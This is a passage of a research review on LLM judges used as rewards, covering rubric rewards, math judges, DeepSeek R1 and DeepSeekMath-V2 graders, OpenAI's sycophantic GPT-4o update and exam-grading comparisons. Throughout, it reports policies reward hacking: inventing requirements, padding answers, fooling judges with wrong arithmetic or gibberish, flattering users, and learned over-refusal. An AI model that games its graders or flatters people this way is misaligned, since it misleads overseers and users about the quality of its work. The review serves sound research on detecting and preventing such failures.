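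Pairwise judging did not prevent reward hacking. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to pick the better of two answers. Each answer's reward was the share of other answers in its group that it beat. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs, but the policy trained with it hacked the reward. The reasoning judge agreed on 94.8% of pairs, and the Llama policy trained with it scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts. That policy had learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, so GPT-4.1 marked the other answer down for missing them. Training with pairwise judges also took about six times as long.

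These results show the limits of checking a policy with a second LLM judge. If the second judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. If both rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that the two judges share. This comparison gave a clear warning in the runs with non-reasoning judges but none in the runs with the best reasoning judges, even though those policies had stopped doing the task.

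A training judge that copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses, which would explain why only policies trained with such judges learned to fool gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training, but OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b, so a judge from another developer might have been harder to fool. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the outputs, which developers can do with little effort in any training run.

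### Checked by a panel of judges: rubric rewards

A rubric divides a judge's task into smaller questions. If a rubric's criterion k has weight w_k, and s_k is 1 when the judge finds it satisfied and 0 otherwise, the reward is the weighted share of satisfied criteria:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that policies trained on rubric-based rewards did better on medical and science questions than policies trained on a judge's single overall rating. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, examined what such gains consist of.

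Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the other used gpt-oss-120b, which is more accurate but costs much more. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 updates, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many of them all three panel judges rejected.

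| Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected: medical | New credits the panel rejected: science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% on both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, about two-thirds of the policy's apparent improvement was false credit. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The judge was right about most criteria before training, but most of the new credits it gave near the end were wrong because training favours the answers it misjudges.

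The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, such as an answer that named a drug but not its maximum dose when the criterion required both. They gave credit for claims that the answer only implied. They also accepted content that was on the right topic but did not make the specific point the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions.

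Even a perfectly applied rubric can reward worse answers. For the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The table shows how their ratings without the rubric changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

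| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics probably contributed to this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or that penalised unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong. As training went on, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

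This makes gains on rubric-based benchmarks harder to interpret. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and about 76% of the rubric weight goes to whether an answer includes certain content. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving on HealthBench, but judges without the rubric again preferred the original model. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used HealthBench, so its gains may partly reflect longer and more complete answers, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that earlier paper's policies.

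The panel members are also language models, and they may share a dislike of long answers or miss the same errors. On individual criteria, they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other. This agreement supports the findings on false credits, but not necessarily the panel's overall preferences without a rubric. The team also ran each configuration only once.

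They propose a way to decide when to stop training without using another judge. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's rubric scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best point came within 100 updates of the panel's. But the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run. The measure can be used to detect that a policy has begun to exploit a weak judge, but probably not that the rubric itself is incomplete.

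Others have tried to make the rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each update, so that the policy doesn't keep optimising the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and repairs defects in a rubric before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study the problem by planting known biases in a judge, so they can see when a policy starts to exploit each one.

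### Checked by an answer key: wrong sums that look right

Math problems allow a more reliable check. The judge sees only the problem and the solution, and the researchers compare the final answer with an answer key that isn't used to compute the reward.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems and judge its own answers. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer, using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run where the answer key determined the pairs, the acceptance rate did not rise and accuracy improved by three percentage points.

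The accuracy was low because Zhou had told the model to answer in a short fixed format without reasoning first. This left many wrong answers for training to exploit. If a policy has accuracy a, and its judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy is

$$a(1-m) + (1-a)f - a = (1-a)f - am \le 1 - a$$

With an accuracy of 0.2, the gap can be at most 0.8, and Zhou measured about 0.74. When the model reasoned first, its accuracy was 0.84, so the gap could be at most 0.16, and it was 0.09. The gap can therefore be largest on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong, which are often the tasks developers most want to improve.

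Other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Qwen3-14B's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 77%, and a Llama judge's rose from 48% to 57%. Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. Training against such a three-judge panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85% of wrong answers after this training, up from 56%.

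When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, reward hacking occurred in only three of five runs.

Some judges also accept replies much less convincing than these arithmetic errors. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that even strong judges can accept trivial replies that contain no real answer, and introduced Master-RM, a grader trained to resist them.

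*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested 12 policy-judge combinations, again on GSM8K but with GRPO. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. The table shows accuracy on 200 held-out problems for five of the combinations and for a run rewarded by the answer key.

| Policy | Source of reward | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 150 updates | Answers the judge accepts |
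|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 33% | 2% | 62%, rising to 100% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B | 33% | 30% | 60%, rising to 88% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 43% | 78%, rising to 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 61% | 59% | 69%, rising to 90% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 61% | 66%, rising to 78% |
| 1.5B | Answer key | 61% | 65% | – |

No judge raised average accuracy by more than four points at any stage, and weak judges made the policies much worse. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution in which the larger policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

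Training with the answer key as the reward raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points on a bigger test of 500 problems, so that policy could improve when given a good reward. The answer key did not clearly help the smaller policy, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. All the models are small, and stronger judges could do better.

A developer who tracked accuracy during training could have missed the problem, because the accuracy of the policies' sampled answers rose with 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 50% to 72%. In the four cases Wang examined, accuracy rose mostly because the policy sampled its most likely answer more often, while the accuracy of that answer barely changed.

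Better judges were harder to exploit. Wang found that judges that more often scored a right answer above a wrong one before training ended up accepting fewer additional wrong answers (a rank correlation of −0.69). In two comparisons that Wang planned in advance, policies exploited the judge sooner where the gap in ability between judge and policy was larger. Some researchers expect this gap to matter most, but twelve combinations are too few to separate its effect from that of the judge's own ability. Size alone was not a reliable guide, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families differed greatly.

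### Which errors spread to new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked which of a judge's errors a policy carries over to questions it was not trained on. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so guessing raised the expected reward only if the policy was right more than half the time. They checked whether answers were actually correct against an answer key, supplemented by an audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5. Human annotators agreed with the audit on 93% of the items they could settle.

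When a judge rewarded a wrong answer to one question, the policy learned that answer, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The effect of correct verdicts carried over just as little. Even policies trained with the answer key or with Sonnet were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where they disagreed.

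When judges made errors about a whole category, the effects did spread to new questions. At their normal setting, the judges accepted too many wrong answers to teach a policy to abstain, so Yue and Vance made them stricter. The strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. The Llama policy had correctly answered only 12 questions of this kind among its 750 training questions, and one judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, when tested on questions outside the training set, the policy refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known but still named nearly all the present-day capitals.

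To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed the 12 verdicts by hand and nothing else. The policy refused 5% of the questions about former capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Policies trained on strict judges still knew most of the answers they withheld. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", these policies correctly answered at least 90% of the questions they had refused. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss, because policies trained with random rejections refused about the same total number of questions whose answers they knew.

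A panel did not help, because the judges mostly rejected the same answers. A strict majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers, and the two policies then refused to give 85% and 95% of the former capitals they could previously name.

Yue and Vance also tried a reward that needs no judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works. A score of 100 means every answer was right, and each "I don't know" counts for 50.

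| Source of reward | Score on new questions | Former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge shown a reference answer | 85.9 | 0% |
| Policy's own majority vote | 82.9 | 11% |
| Qwen judge, normal setting | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, strictest setting | 69.0 | 98% |

Across both policies and three sets of questions, the majority vote scored only 0.2 points below the answer key on average. This average makes the vote look slightly better than it is, because the vote beat the key on NQ-open, where the key wrongly rejected more than a third of the right answers. On the other two sets, the vote was about 1.2 points behind.

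The vote also fails when a policy gives the same wrong answer in most of its samples. On one set of questions, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of 32 samples agreed, so a threshold of 20 rewarded many wrong answers. Developers would need some labelled questions to set the threshold. The answers would also have to be short enough to match exactly, which rules out essays. Yue and Vance did not establish whether blind spots spread in the same way in open-ended writing.

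A policy can also apply a judge's style preferences to new questions. When judges rewarded long answers, the policies wrote longer answers to such questions in all eight runs that tested this. That result is probably the most relevant to essays, because a policy can use the same style for any topic.

### Tying the judge to an outside check

Showing the judge a reference answer gave the best results in Yue and Vance's experiments, averaging about 3.1 points above the majority vote. Somebody has to supply the reference answers, but Zhou found a way to do without them when the judge can solve the problem itself.

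When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution, it still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's solution throughout.

In a stricter version used as the reward, the judge never saw the policy's solution and accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat. The method also depends on the judge's ability. When judges picked the best of 16 programs, committing to a solution of their own first made an 8-billion-parameter judge less overconfident but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong.

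RLAC (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, 2025) limits the judge's role in another way. A critic model predicts the most likely mistake in an output, such as a false claim or an input on which a program fails. An external validator then checks whether the mistake is real, and the result is used to train both the critic and the policy. The policy gets no extra reward for output that merely appeals to the critic, because the validator determines the reward. It can still be rewarded for output with mistakes that the critic overlooks, though training the critic should make these rarer.

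Validators are hard to find for open-ended work. A program can run a test and a search can check a date, but neither can settle whether an essay's argument is original or a joke is funny. The reward for those qualities would still depend on a judge's opinion.

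## What developers report from their own training runs

Most of the policies in the training experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer. AI companies train much larger models on many kinds of tasks at once, and some have described how graders behaved in those runs. These accounts are closer to real practice than the experiments, but the companies choose what to disclose and rarely publish the comparison runs needed to isolate a grader's effect.

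### DeepSeek-R1: rules for reasoning, a learned reward in small doses

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters (37 billion active per token), in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also describes an earlier model, R1-Zero, trained using GRPO with rewards based only on fixed rules. The rules compared mathematical answers with known ones, ran programs on test cases, and checked that the reasoning was between the right markers. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

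The team used neither an outcome reward model nor a process reward model for this. They had found that a learned reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, and retraining it would have taken extra compute and complicated the pipeline.

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the R1 project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history from the R1 paper, lists three reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The third is that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a pipeline for retraining it. DeepSeek also gave up on tree search, partly because the value model that guides the search was hard to train.

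DeepSeek published these reasons without the results behind them, so outsiders can't tell how good its PRM was or how long training ran before the policy exploited it. "Inevitably" also looks too strong, because two small policies later trained on the unsupervised PRM alone without any sign of reward hacking. DeepSeek's decision may still have been right, because it had answer keys for its reasoning problems, and a PRM would have had to beat those by enough to justify its cost and risk.

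DeepSeek did use learned rewards for general requests, which had no answer key. R1's last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and the team added the preference-based reward only for the last 400 because they had seen longer training on it lead to reward hacking. A revised version of the paper includes a graph of such a run, in which the helpfulness reward model's score rises while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls.

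Guo and colleagues present this as reward hacking caused by biases in the reward model, but the graph doesn't quite establish that. Training for helpfulness might reduce a model's programming skill even if the reward measured helpfulness perfectly. The team would need human ratings to show that the answers had become less helpful.

This brief use seems not to have caused the same damage. R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 over the last stage, although that stage also included rule-based rewards for reasoning. On two benchmarks of general requests, its score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2.0) and from 75.6 to 92.3 (ArenaHard). GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks, so the gains show only that a second LLM judge rated the new answers higher, which is weaker evidence than human approval.

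DeepSeek also used an LLM judge to prepare training data. For some questions that rules could not check, the team gave its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 the question, a reference answer and R1's answer, and asked whether R1's was correct. They kept only correct solutions and trained a model to imitate them. In total, they collected about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and programming. Selecting solutions once gives a policy much less chance to exploit the judge than training it on the judge's scores does.

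Guo and colleagues concede that they have no reliable reward for writing and similar tasks. For these tasks, they relied on human annotation and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. They call scaling it further an open challenge.

### Karpathy on judges that reward nonsense

In an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, why feedback on each step had not replaced outcome rewards. Karpathy answered that nobody has an obvious way to assign partial credit automatically, and that the LLM judges labs use for this are "gameable". He also criticized outcome rewards, comparing them to "sucking supervision through a straw" because of the credit-assignment problem.

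He recalled a run in which an LLM judge graded solutions to mathematics problems. Training went well until the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions from that point began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge's training data had included no such text, and the judge gave these solutions full marks.

This is a clear case of extremal Goodhart. Zhou's policies fooled judges with plausible arithmetic, but anyone reading one of these outputs would have seen the problem immediately.

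Karpathy's rule of thumb is that training against an LLM judge may work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. This is too low as a general limit, since DeepSeek ran 400 steps with a preference reward and released the result. Steps also aren't a standard unit, because batch size and learning rate determine how much each one changes the policy. Karpathy named no lab, model or date, so the judge may have been weak by current standards. His description of the mechanism is more credible than his numbers, because the controlled experiments with PRMs produced similar collapses.

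The obvious fix is to add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero. Karpathy expects the retrained judge to have an effectively endless number of other blind spots. He thinks several rounds of retraining would probably make them harder to find, but he isn't sure.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a grader with its own grader

In November 2025, ten months after R1, DeepSeek reported a large training run that depended on a repeatedly retrained LLM judge. The task was writing mathematical proofs, where checking a final answer is little use because the reasoning itself has to be judged. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to grade proofs and another to write them.

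They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions and had a model write proofs, which mathematicians then sampled and scored. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader learned by reinforcement learning to write a critique and then a score s′. If its output had the right format, it earned

$$1 - |s' - s|$$

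where s is the mathematicians' score.

This reward had a loophole. If a proof deserved 0, the grader could invent a fault, give the proof 0 and receive full reward, much like the judges that reach the right verdict for unsound reasons. So the mathematicians also rated a set of critiques, and the team trained a second grader on those ratings to check whether the faults in a critique were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so that a right score based on an invented fault gets no reward if the second grader detects it.

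The second grader's average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But the first grader had been trained to raise those ratings, so this is the same circular check that made the joke experiment look successful. Ratings from mathematicians would have been more convincing.

The proof writer had a different weakness. When the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of the reward. For an output in the right format,

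$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where s is now the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score for it, and m is the rating of the writer's self-critique. The table shows the highest reward possible in several cases, with m equal to 1.

| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
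| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A writer that reports its proof as hopeless earns 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is correct earns nothing. But both incentives depend on the grader being right. If the grader misses a flaw and gives the proof 1, a writer that reports the flaw gets at most 0.88, and one that doesn't report it can get 1. The self-assessment trains the writer to agree with the grader, so it encourages honest reports only where the grader is accurate.

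The team kept the grader accurate by retraining it as the writer improved. In each round they trained the grader, then started the writer from the grader's weights and trained it to write proofs. The new proofs contained subtler errors, which became training data for the next grader.

Labelling proofs by hand became slow, so the team automated it. The grader wrote many independent critiques of each proof, and the second grader voted on whether the reported faults were real. If the votes upheld enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If the graders found no real fault, it got 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to mathematicians. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that the labels they spot-checked agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure.

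Running more critiques helps with faults that the grader sometimes detects. If each critique has a 5% chance of catching a fault, and the chances are independent, 64 critiques will catch it at least once 96% of the time. If the grader can't detect the fault at all, 64 critiques are no better than one, and the automated procedure would then train the next grader to label the proof as sound.

Mathematicians marked the final competition proofs, so the main results do not depend on either grader. These results show that the model had not merely learned to fool its grader. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 Chinese olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

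The other comparisons are less independent. DeepSeek tested the model on 91 of its own problems and found that it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. But DeepSeek's final grader marked the proofs, which favours a model trained with the same line of graders. On IMO-ProofBench, a public set of 60 proof problems, DeepSeek's experts marked its model's proofs, while the rival models' scores came from the benchmark's creators.

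The competition scores also came from a large search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each one, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. The main results don't include a writer trained without the second grader, so we can't separate the second grader's contribution from that of the retraining or the search. But the search worked only because passing all 64 checks was a good sign that a proof was right, so the grader remained useful on proofs from a writer that had trained against it.

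### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is valid, but there is no comparable standard for a chatbot's replies to personal questions. OpenAI's best-known training failure involved rewarding the model for pleasing users.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model learns from several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

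A small shift in weights can cause this. In a made-up example, the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the candid reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The order flips at one third, although neither signal has become less accurate.

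OpenAI did not disclose the real weights, the primary signal, or how it turned users' ratings into a reward for replies that no user had seen. It presumably trained a model to predict the ratings, in which case a learned grader was involved, but the bias came from the users who gave the ratings.

OpenAI's checks before release showed little sign of a problem. Offline tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn approval would do well on that measure whether or not its advice had improved. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

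None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, an online commentary, collects reactions from two critics of the company. Steven Adler welcomed its plain admission that these tests were missing. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought any use of thumbs-up data was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the numbers look good.

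New tests can introduce their own biases. In DeepSeek's test of R1's safety in 50 languages, an LLM judge classified each reply as safe and relevant (5 points), a refusal (4 points) or unsafe (0 points). A model that refused everything would score 80%, higher than the 74.2% R1 scored without its external safety filter. DeepSeek had found that people agreed with over 95% of a sample of the judge's verdicts on the original Chinese and English questions, so the weakness is in the point values rather than the judge. If a developer used this score as a reward, a policy could learn to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

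### What these accounts leave out

The public record can't show how often graders fail in large training runs. Companies have little reason to publish a failure they catch before release, and OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update only after users had experienced it. DeepSeek described two methods that failed during R1's development, but its report on DeepSeekMath-V2 concentrates on the version that worked. An account of failed attempts to train the proof grader would be at least as useful to other developers as the account of the successful one.

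Cost only partly excuses the missing comparisons. DeepSeek estimates that training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, or about $202,000 at rental prices. Repeating the run with a PRM would cost more, because the PRM has to score every step, but a company of DeepSeek's size could probably afford it. DeepSeek also prepared for R1 with experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, where a comparison would have cost less.

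Testing each change separately isn't enough either. OpenAI's update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of its data, among others, and each had looked beneficial alone. Three changes have eight possible combinations, counting the version with none of them, and the harmful combination may be one that nobody tested. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and claims only that each change "may have played a part". The new reward signal is a plausible main cause, but OpenAI has not published a version of the update trained without it.

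## Comparisons with experts on open-ended tasks

Only experts can reliably tell whether a legal opinion or a piece of medical advice is good, and they often disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade law exams, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.96. An LLM judge's agreement with experts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts agree with each other.

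The two figures are often not comparable. Studies tend to check the judge against the average of several experts, but the experts against each other one at a time. Averaging cancels some of the experts' errors, so any grader agrees better with the average than with a single expert. Suppose that all experts are equally accurate and make independent errors. If two experts' scores correlate at r, a further expert's scores would correlate with the average of k experts at

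$$r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

If two experts' scores differ by d points on average and the errors are normal, a further expert would differ from the average of k experts by

$$d\sqrt{\frac{k+1}{2k}}$$

A judge has to match these figures to do as well as one more expert.

### Computer-science exams

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges mark answers to the programming questions in a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had independently marked each script out of 35 points. The judges saw the question, the rubric, a reference solution and the student's code. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the two markers' average by 1.64 points, while the markers differed from each other by 2.61.

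A third human marker would differ from that average by about 2.26 points, so the judge's lead is smaller than it looks, but still substantial. In the team's own like-for-like test, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also more accurate than a human marker, and GPT-5.5 was about as accurate. Claude Opus 5 and the open-weights models with their standard prompts were less accurate.

The team repeated the test on a machine-learning exam taken by 1,038 students and worth about 65 points. The table gives average errors in points for a neutral prompt and a "strict" one.

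| Grader | Vision exam, neutral | Vision exam, strict | Machine-learning exam, neutral | Machine-learning exam, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, against each other | 2.61 | – | 5.13 | – |
| A third person (estimate) | 2.26 | – | 4.44 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | – |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 5.75 | 7.53 | 9.02 |

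The strict prompt described the judge as a harsh teaching assistant and instructed it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and never give partial credit if the code did not run correctly. An instructor might easily write a similar prompt. On the vision exam, it raised the average error to 8 points or more for 14 of the 17 open-weights models, about three times the gap between human markers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave practically every student zero, so a policy trained with their scores as rewards would learn nothing.

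The ban on partial credit was enough on its own to stop two of three models from grading, perhaps because it contradicted the rubric, which awarded partial credit. The harsh tone was not the cause, since Mistral still failed to grade when the prompt called the assistant "fair" but kept the two instructions about withholding credit. Some judges followed the rubric in their explanation but the ban in their score. In two runs that the team checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the scripts that scored zero had explanations that listed partial credit.

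On the machine-learning exam, the same prompt made ten open-weights models grade less accurately and seven more accurately. Most of those seven had been too generous with the neutral prompt, so the extra harshness offset their generosity. Lowering the average error this way does not mean the judge ranks the scripts any better.

A developer also could not have used the models' results on one exam to choose a judge for the other. Across the 17 open-weights models, the rank correlation between their errors on the two exams was −0.07. Fine-tuning was more dependable. After light training on about 3,900 human-marked examples from both exams, five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters did at least as well as a human marker, and harsh prompts changed their average error by at most 0.32 points. A model fine-tuned on one exam also improved on the other.

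### Law exams

In a German law exam, students write a long opinion on a case, and more than one line of argument can earn full marks. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 45 solutions to 15 cases. Each case had one solution by a person without AI, one by a person using an LLM, and one by an LLM alone. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution blind.

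The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded with a reference solution and ten general criteria. On the solutions written by people, its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the three reviewers' scores. Another reviewer would be expected to reach about 0.73, given the single-reviewer reliability of 0.63, so the judge did roughly as well as a human reviewer. On average, it was as strict as the reviewers. The reviewers themselves disagreed widely, with a gap of 23.9 points out of 100 between their highest and lowest scores.

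*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 models on 87 student scripts, 16 from a timed mock exam in public law and 71 from a take-home paper in criminal law. Given a sample solution and a rubric, GPT-5 reached a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the public-law instructor, as did human assistants who used the same rubric. The comparison is fair because both figures measure agreement with the same instructor. But GPT-5 had the best result of 27 models, on only 16 scripts, so regression toward the mean suggests that it would do somewhat worse on new ones.

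In criminal law, GPT-5 reached a kappa of only 0.60, and there is no figure for agreement between human graders. The scripts were more than four times as long, research assistants had graded them, and a legal expert wrote the rubric for the study. The lower kappa could reflect a weaker judge, noisier human grades, or a rubric that did not match how the assistants had graded.

A judge's agreement with a majority of experts is not directly comparable to the experts' agreement with each other, because the majority is usually more accurate than any one expert. Nagl's review gives both figures for Legal Research Bench, which uses yes-or-no criteria written by attorneys. Judges from three providers agreed with the majority of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with each other at 0.64. If the answers satisfy half the criteria and the attorneys err independently,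 a kappa of 0.64 means that each attorney is right 90% of the time and their majority 97% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate attorney would then agree with that majority at about 0.76, slightly better than the judges did.

LLM judges can also miss an error that experts consider fatal. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) used the qualifying exam for Poland's public-procurement appeals board. A judge given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three model-written judgments at 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three. Three scripts are too few to estimate a rate, and the committee's remarks about AI suggest that its members knew a model had written the scripts, which may have made them harsher. Still, ordinary differences in severity don't explain a gap of at least 48 points. A judge that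 deducts a few points for each missing element doesn't reproduce a rule that one serious mistake fails the whole script.

Agreement among LLM judges doesn't show that they agree with experts. Nagl describes a Thai bar-exam study in which three examiners disagreed about how to grade some answers that the regulations didn't cover. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. A developer who counted the judges' votes would have concluded that the question was nearly settled.

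### Rubric checks in research, coding and medicine

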